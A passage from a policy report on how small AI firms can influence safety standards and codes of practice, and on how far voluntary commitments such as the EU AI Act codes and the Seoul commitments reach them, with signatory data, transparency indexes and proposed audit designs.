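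Companies that signed the code have since formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help apply it consistently. Several signatories are small, and the taskforce could matter to them because its members can argue for less demanding readings of vague phrases. "Adequate documentation", for example, can mean two pages or 200. A firm that only builds on other companies' models has no comparable role in the taskforce.

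### Closed and open industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the main safety body for the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. To join, a company has to develop frontier models and show a commitment to their safety. The small model lab couldn't join because its model isn't advanced enough. It can read what the Forum publishes, but it doesn't get the information about threats and weaknesses that members share with one another.

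Other bodies are easier to join. Volunteers at OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, maintain a list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. Anyone can contribute for free. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, develops tests in working groups of companies and academics. Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and civil society groups to write guidance. These organisations need people who know how products fail in use, and a 12-person firm may have one.

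Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, recommends technical societies such as the IEEE and the ACM as another place where ordinary developers can shape practice. She also mentions research finding that people didn't use the ACM's code of ethics when organisations adopted it and did nothing else. Helping to write a document therefore has limited value if nobody promotes it or explains how to apply it.

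### Small organisations that shaped practice

In June 2022 three startups, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published joint principles for deploying language models. They recommended that developers publish rules against misuse and enforce them, look for unintended harm before release, document known weaknesses and share what they learn. Anthropic expressed support, as did two companies far larger than any of the three, Microsoft and Google (through its cloud division).

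It is harder to tell whether the principles changed what anyone did. OpenAI already had usage rules. Most large model suppliers now have them, but they also had legal and commercial reasons to adopt such rules. The principles may have made the rules more uniform.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, influenced the debate with an experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its paper with Britain's AI Security Institute and others, tested whether removing dangerous text before training makes an open-weight model safer. The researchers searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier to judge the flagged documents. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, and compared them.

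The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and did about as well on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtering held up more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection for a model connected to a search engine.

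The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. Training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, assuming 550 billion tokens of text, and would cost roughly $32,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Filtering costs grow with the amount of text, not the size of the model. On those figures, the small model lab could filter 17 trillion tokens for about $10,000, compared with $1.8 million for its training run. The lab would also need staff to choose the search terms and check the classifier's mistakes.

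OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from its training data before EleutherAI used the method. EleutherAI contributed a public comparison and models that other researchers could attack. Moonshot used a similar approach when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, although that doesn't prove it got the idea from EleutherAI.

Small companies signed the child-safety commitments that Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, launched with All Tech Is Human in April 2024. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and Metaphysic, which makes synthetic video, agreed to the same principles as Amazon, Google and Meta. The signatories promised to keep abuse material out of training data, test whether their models could produce it, and continue to guard against it after release.

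Thorn led the drafting, so the small signatories mostly adopted a norm instead of writing one. Thorn then published progress reports on three small companies, Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke. The reports listed the measures each company said it had taken, which made the promises easier to check. But they relied on information from the companies, and without a comparison with similar companies that hadn't signed, nobody can say how much of the work the companies would have done anyway.

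Of these cases, EleutherAI's is the best evidence that a small organisation can affect safety practice without sitting on any committee. EleutherAI had partners and computing power that most 12-person firms lack, but such a firm could publish something more modest, such as a test of how software that ranks job applicants treats gaps in employment.

### The capture argument

Critics argue that large companies steer standard-setting towards their own interests. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that JTC 21's standards may favour large companies over citizens and SMEs. Corporate Europe Observatory makes the fullest case, based on its count of experts and interviews with more than ten participants.

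Its best example is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI that some small firms already pay auditors to certify them against. A Microsoft employee edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. Large American companies pushed Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard, according to an expert who sat on both committees. Others objected that it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh people's rights against its profits. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

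The European Commission sided with the objectors and ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose. Large companies had set the starting point but didn't get the result they wanted. Small firms also lost out, because they had to wait longer for a usable standard. Those that had bought an ISO 42001 certificate learned that it would not give them the legal presumption they might have hoped for.

In reply to the capture argument, the Commission says that turning law into technical specifications requires industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of the standards' content meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press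 standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman judged only the Commission's conduct, so the decision doesn't settle whether JTC 21 has the right mix of members.

The point about expertise is stronger for some norms than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic know more than any small firm about testing whether an advanced model could help someone attack a power grid, but they may not know more than the hiring-software firm about how recruiters use a ranked list, or what happens when a small employer receives only eight applications. Early drafts need people who know the subject, and for many high-risk products some of those people work at small companies.

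The critics also disagree about what large companies do with their influence. Corporate Europe Observatory fears that standards will be too light, while Kilian and colleagues fear they will be too burdensome for startups. A single standard could be both if, for example, it required ten written procedures for managing bias but set no limit on how biased a product may be. A multinational that already has the procedures would comply at once, the hiring-software firm would spend weeks writing them, and applicants might be no better off.

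JTC 21's chair told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. Kilian and colleagues recommend more standards based on measurable thresholds, which leave companies free to decide how to meet them. That would suit a small firm with a good product and few written procedures, but a firm that took no part in choosing the thresholds would still have to accept them.

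### Whether the remedies work

One remedy is to pay small firms' experts to take part in standards work. StandICT, an EU programme, offered European standards specialists €2.925 million over two years. At €14,500 a year each, that would support about 100 people across every area of digital technology. Kilian and colleagues consider the amount insufficient and note that the programme isn't aimed specifically at startups. Nobody seems to have measured whether the funded experts' attendance changed a standard.

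An association can spread the cost of one expert over thousands of firms. SBS receives an average of €1.65 million a year in EU grants for standards work on all subjects. Olabarria's *Advancing inclusivity* reports that SBS had 71 experts in 2023, 17 of them in information and communication technology. SBS now leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory says that people in this role have significant power at the international level because they decide when a group has reached consensus.

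Leading that group is the best available evidence that paid representation gives small firms real access, but it doesn't show that the resulting standards will be easier for them to follow. An association's expert also has to represent bakeries, machine makers and software firms at once, and may not know how a ranking tool works.

Comment periods are the cheapest remedy, but their effect is the hardest to judge, since a drafting group can read 1,000 comments and change little, or make a major change because of one. National standards bodies could measure the effect by recording the size of each company that comments and whether the drafters accepted its proposal. If drafters accepted 40 percent of proposals from large companies and 10 percent from small ones, more comment periods would do little good unless small firms also got help writing their proposals. If the rates were similar, the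 main problem would be that too few small firms comment.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends combining funding, liaison roles and diversity mandates. Some national bodies already do part of this. According to ECOS, 57 percent of national bodies permanently include representatives of small firms and social interests in their governing or advisory bodies, while 27 percent have no such arrangement. Researchers could compare the two groups to see whether small firms in countries with permanent seats send more experts and get more of their proposals accepted.

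### Routes for a firm with a few days a year

The table lists the main routes from cheapest to most expensive. The days are illustrative, at €480 each.

| Route | Days a year | Staff cost | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the newsletter on AI standards | 1 | €480 | learn which drafts are coming |
| Report a problem to a trade association | 1 | €480, plus any membership fee | have someone else raise it in meetings |
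| Comment on one draft standard | 3 | €1,440 | propose new wording before the vote |
| Contribute to an open project such as OWASP's list | 4 | €1,920 | write or edit part of the guidance |
| Sign the EU code and follow its taskforce (model providers only) | 6 | €2,880, plus the cost of meeting the code | argue about how to interpret the code |
| Join a national committee and a JTC 21 working group | 24 | €11,520, plus fees and travel | help write the standard |

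The hiring-software firm could take the first three routes in five days, at a cost of €2,400. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers both JTC 21 and the international committee, and is free to read. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *DIGITAL SME signs a liaison agreement with CEN-CENELEC’s JTC21*, invites members to send in points that its representatives can raise. In Germany, the *AI standardisation* page of the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, directs small firms to DIN, where they can register to read and comment on drafts.

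The firm should save most of its time for the draft that affects its product most, probably the one on managing bias. The drafters can do little with a complaint that the draft is too burdensome. If a clause requires a separate internal team to review each bias test, for example, the firm could propose adding that a company with fewer than 50 staff may use an outside reviewer instead, and explain how it would use one.

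## Whether voluntary norms reach smaller firms

A firm can follow a safety norm it had no part in writing. If the norm is voluntary, the firm decides how far to go. It can sign the commitment, publish what it calls for, do the promised work, and let an outsider check that work. Each step usually takes more effort than the one before. The small model lab could sign a pledge in an afternoon, but it would need weeks to write a safety framework, and following the framework would take staff time for as long as the lab built models. An outside check would cost money and might go badly.

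Claims about a norm's success depend on which step people count. Suppose 100 firms sign a commitment, 60 publish a framework, 30 follow it and five let an outsider check. A government could correctly say that the norm has reached 100 firms, and a critic could correctly say that it has reached five.

### Signing

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first 16 signatories included large companies such as Amazon and Samsung and the startups Cohere, Inflection AI and Mistral, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Nvidia, the coding startup Magic and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. MLex (2025) reported the Chinese additions three days before the next summit, in Paris.

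Who signed depended partly on whom the organisers approached. They contacted Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and only Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, signed at the time. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautions that the others did not necessarily lack interest. If nobody contacted a small lab, its absence from the signatories doesn't mean it refused.

The two EU codes of practice are open to any company of the right kind. The table compares them with the Seoul commitments and an earlier set of promises that the White House obtained in 2023.

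| Norm | Signatories | Smaller companies among them |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 | Cohere, Inflection AI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul commitments | 20 | Magic, Cohere, Mistral and several others |
| EU code for general-purpose models | 21 in September 2026, plus xAI for one chapter | about 13 |
| EU code on AI-generated content | 266 in November 2026 | about half of the first 190 |

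"Smaller" here mostly means smaller than Google or Amazon. Mistral and Cohere can afford a safety department, so they are not small in the stricter sense.

The list of signatories to the general-purpose code has shrunk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight little-known signatories were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

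The European Commission does not say why it removed the eight companies from its list. If they withdrew, the code lost more than a quarter of its signatories in five months, all of them little-known firms. If they never had a general-purpose model, the Commission was only correcting the list.

Apart from Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow, the September list has 13 names, including Mistral, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the French startup Pleias. Most of the 13 are smaller developers, and most probably have to follow only the code's lighter chapters.

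The code on AI-generated content, which sets out how companies should mark and label material made with AI, has many more signatories. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission describes about half of them as small and recent companies. By 18 November there were 266 signatories.

This code is easier for a small firm to sign than the Seoul commitments. A legal duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, so many companies had to comply anyway, and the code gave them a method that regulators accept. Companies that wanted to be on the first published list of signatories had to send their form to the European Commission by 27 July. The task is also narrow, and labelling a picture takes far less expertise than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

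The code also has a section for deployers, which most norms for AI developers lack. Section 1 is for companies that provide generative AI systems or marking tools, and Section 2 is for organisations that use such systems. Section 1 has 103 signatories and Section 2 has 219. Of these, 56 organisations signed both sections and 163, or 61 percent of the total, signed only as deployers. They include the jeweller Bulgari, Romania's central bank and several Greek news sites.

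The hiring-software firm can't sign the code for general-purpose models, but it could sign Section 1 of the content code if it added a tool that writes job advertisements. Ashby and Radancy, which both sell recruitment software, have already signed that section.

The EU's code on AI-generated content has 12 times as many signatories as its code for general-purpose models. A likely reason is that far more organisations are eligible to sign the content code. Legal force can't explain the gap, since both codes rest on duties in the AI Act. If, for example, 60 companies offered general-purpose models in the EU and 200,000 organisations published AI-generated material that the law covers, 35 percent of those eligible would have signed the general-purpose code and about 0.1 percent the content code. Nobody seems to know either total, so the signatory counts alone can't show which code has spread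 further among the firms it was meant for.

The count of 266 may overstate the number of separate decisions. Fourteen of the entries are local offices of two agency networks, McCann and Universal Media, in cities such as Belgrade, Skopje and Zagreb. Their head offices may have decided once for the whole region.

### Publishing what was promised

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which companies have published frameworks. A copy of the page from December 2025 lists 12 companies with frameworks, six without and two with partial documents. METR had listed the same 12 and the same six in March,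 so no new company had published a framework in nine months.

| Home country | Published a framework | Partial document | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | | | Mistral |
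| China | | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the number of broken promises to eight. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework on 3 June 2026. It doesn't cover the other four companies.

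The six organisations without a framework are all among the 12 fairly young ones on the list. The eight established companies all published something, though IBM's and Samsung's documents were incomplete. Country also seems to matter. Four of the five younger American companies published a framework, compared with two of the seven younger organisations elsewhere. Twenty signatories are too few to separate the effects of age and country with any confidence, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined only shortly before the deadline.

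Smaller companies such as Magic and Cohere have published safety frameworks, although the contents vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks 12 such frameworks for nine features, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, security for model weights and conditions for stopping development. Magic's framework has seven and Cohere's has four. Nvidia's has five, although Nvidia has far more money than either company. The frameworks from Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine.

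Magic got this far partly by postponing detailed tests. Its policy describes illustrative levels of danger, and the company promises the tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Its business customers are more likely to face these risks than a biological weapon, but the Seoul commitments were mainly about severe risks.

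Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided eight commitments from 2023, on matters such as adversarial testing and bug bounties, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

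The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

Most of the ten companies outside the Forum are not small, so this gap does not simply separate large companies from small ones. Size made little difference among the ten. Cohere, Inflection AI, Scale AI and Stability AI averaged about 38 percent, and the six older companies, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia, averaged about 42 percent. Developing the most advanced models and belonging to a body that publishes advice on meeting such commitments seem to have mattered more.

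Some of the scores also depend on whether a promise suited the company. Companies with no audio or image models received full scores for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Eleven companies, some of which did little model development, scored zero for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for each part of the supply chain. For the hiring-software firm, that could mean replacing a meaningless promise to protect model weights with a useful one to retest its rankings whenever the supplier changes the model.

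Smaller companies did much better on one measure of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, including training data, risk tests and the number of users.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
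| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Writer, AI21 Labs, Mistral and Midjourney are all far smaller than Google. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers or to both. This fits the argument that customers' questions can spread a norm, although a company may also choose business customers because it is already careful.

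The effort companies put into reporting also explains part of the ranking. The top three wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers had to gather public information on the bottom three. Signatories of the EU's general-purpose AI code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. That doesn't show that signing made them more open. Mistral signed, but its score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025. Some of that drop may be due to the researchers changing many of the indicators.

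Most small firms build on other companies' models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on these firms, recording public information on 30 AI agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers cited a safety framework for 15 of the agents, and ten had no framework. Yet only five had none of the security and management certificates that business customers ask for, such as SOC 2.

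Staufer and colleagues found no information from developers for 135 of 240 safety entries, which covered things such as test results and known incidents. Business agents had the highest share of missing entries, at 66 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat products. The large AI companies reported the most. Only four agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had a safety report on the agent itself rather than just the underlying model.

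The agent index also credits Zhipu with a safety framework, although the *AI Safety Index* says it has none. The two indexes define the term differently. In the agent index, Staufer and colleagues count general documents on responsible AI, while the Seoul commitments call for thresholds for severe risk.

None of this covers typical small firms. The agent index included a product only if it attracted heavy public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or already belonged to a prominent group such as the Frontier Model Forum. A 12-person firm would rarely qualify, and it probably publishes less than the companies that qualified.

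### Doing the work

A published framework doesn't show that anyone follows it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting theirs into practice. Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to a survey, and the institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

The index can be used to roughly compare companies' documents with their conduct. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence from 37 indicators. One area covers the quality of safety frameworks. Another, called current harms, is closer to conduct because it includes safety benchmarks, user privacy, reported incidents and military use.

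| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework grade | Current harms grade | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | signed and published | B- | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | signed and published | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | signed and published | C | C | C |
| Meta | signed and published | C- | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | signed, no framework | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | C- | D- |
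| xAI | signed and published | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | signed, no framework | F | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best in both areas, but the pattern does not hold for lower-ranked companies. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework but got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which had one. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and both EU codes and came last overall. The grades reflect the judgment of experts chosen by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, and the companies are all large or well funded. The grades still show that signing a commitment is a poor guide to how a company behaves.

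A company can also weaken a promise after publishing it. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's list would not show these changes, because the number of published frameworks would still be 12. Small firms that copied an early framework could end up with a stricter policy than the company that wrote it.

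Some companies do safety work without signing or publishing much. Moonshot AI isn't a Seoul signatory, and its agent tied for the least safety information in the agent index, with one entry out of eight. Yet the company cut cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed was preparing for the law rather than keeping a public pledge. Signature counts don't capture work like this, so they can understate a norm's reach as well as overstate it.

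Smith and colleagues surveyed product workers at more ordinary companies, but didn't ask whether the workers' employers had signed any pledges, so the survey can't show whether pledges made a difference.

### Letting someone check

Third-party testing is rare even among well-known products. Staufer and colleagues found it documented for only three of the 30 agents, all made by Anthropic or OpenAI. HubSpot hired a company to look for security weaknesses in its agent builder but published neither the method nor the results.

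The norms themselves make it hard to check whether companies follow them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no system to monitor its commitments or to tell the public what companies had done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria for managing risk. The scores were low, and many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field.

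A small firm can easily make a vague promise, but it is hard for anyone to check whether the firm kept it. If the small model lab promised "appropriate testing before release", a reviewer would have to decide what counted as appropriate. If it promised to run three named tests on every model and publish the scores within a week, the reviewer could check in an hour.

The European Commission says that for companies that sign the EU's general-purpose AI code, it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* puts the maximum fine for breaking the underlying duties at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can therefore check compliance, which the Seoul organisers never could. But its staff could easily spend all their time on OpenAI and Google, in which case the code would cover small companies like Pleias without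 anyone checking whether they followed it. The Commission could show whether this is happening by publishing how many signatories of each size it examines each year.

### When norms spread

Smaller firms seem most willing to sign when the law already requires the task, the task is narrow, and the norm fits what the firm does. The content code meets all these conditions, and signing it also saves a firm from inventing its own method of compliance. A young company that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to write a demanding document and got little in return except a better reputation. METR's free template makes that document easier to write, but six signatories still had no such document at the end of 2025.

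Commercial pressure probably matters more for what firms publish. The most transparent developers sell to businesses, and makers of AI agents are more likely to hold a certificate that customers recognise than to cite a safety framework. If commercial pressure does matter more, makers of companion chatbots and other consumer products will be among the last to adopt voluntary norms.

A simpler explanation is that companies sign codes that describe what they already do. If 250 of the content code's 266 signatories were labelling AI-generated material before the code existed, at most 16 started labelling it because of the code. The code might still have been useful, since organisations that label content in the same way are easier to check than organisations that each use their own system. But it would not show that a voluntary norm can change what a reluctant firm does.

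One way to separate these explanations is to compare when firms adopt voluntary standards with when their legal duties begin. Many companies signed the content code in the weeks before the marking duty began. If small makers of hiring software adopt voluntary standards mainly in the months before December 2027, when their own duties start, the law is probably the main cause. If they adopt them steadily from now on, customers or the firms' own convictions are more likely causes.

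### An audit that starts with every eligible firm

A better audit would start with a list of firms that could have signed, rather than a list of signatories. For the general-purpose code, researchers could search public model libraries and company websites for every developer whose model is large enough to qualify. For hiring software, they could combine business registers, trade-fair catalogues and the supplier lists of large employers. They should publish the list before the audit so that companies can correct it.

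The researchers could randomly pick 200 firms with fewer than 50 staff and 200 larger ones from a large enough list, then record how many had signed and published. If 10 percent of the small firms had signed, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. In the next, more expensive stage, the researchers would ask each firm for dated records of its tests from before and after it signed, and outside testers would repeat one of those tests on the current product.

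Many firms would refuse. Only four of the 30 developers in the agent index sent substantive comments, and five of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* answered its survey. The researchers should report refusals separately for each size group. Some firms may have something to hide, but others may not have time to reply, and treating both as failures would make small firms look worse than they are.

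This audit would measure reach but not whether signing changes what firms do. To find that out, researchers could take 200 small firms that had not signed a suitable code and offer half of them, chosen at random, free help with signing. Suppose that a year later 60 percent of the firms with the offer had signed, compared with 10 percent of the rest, and 50 percent of the first group had run a proper bias test, compared with 30 percent of the second. The offer would have raised signing by 50 percentage points and testing by 20. Among the firms that signed because of the offer, an estimated 40 percent (20 divided by 50) would have started testing because they signed.

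The calculation works only if the offer affected testing solely by getting firms to sign. The helpers would therefore have to limit their help to the form and its terms, and give no advice on how to test. If both groups tested equally often, signing probably changed little, and governments would do better to spend the money on test tools or inspections than on recruiting more signatories.
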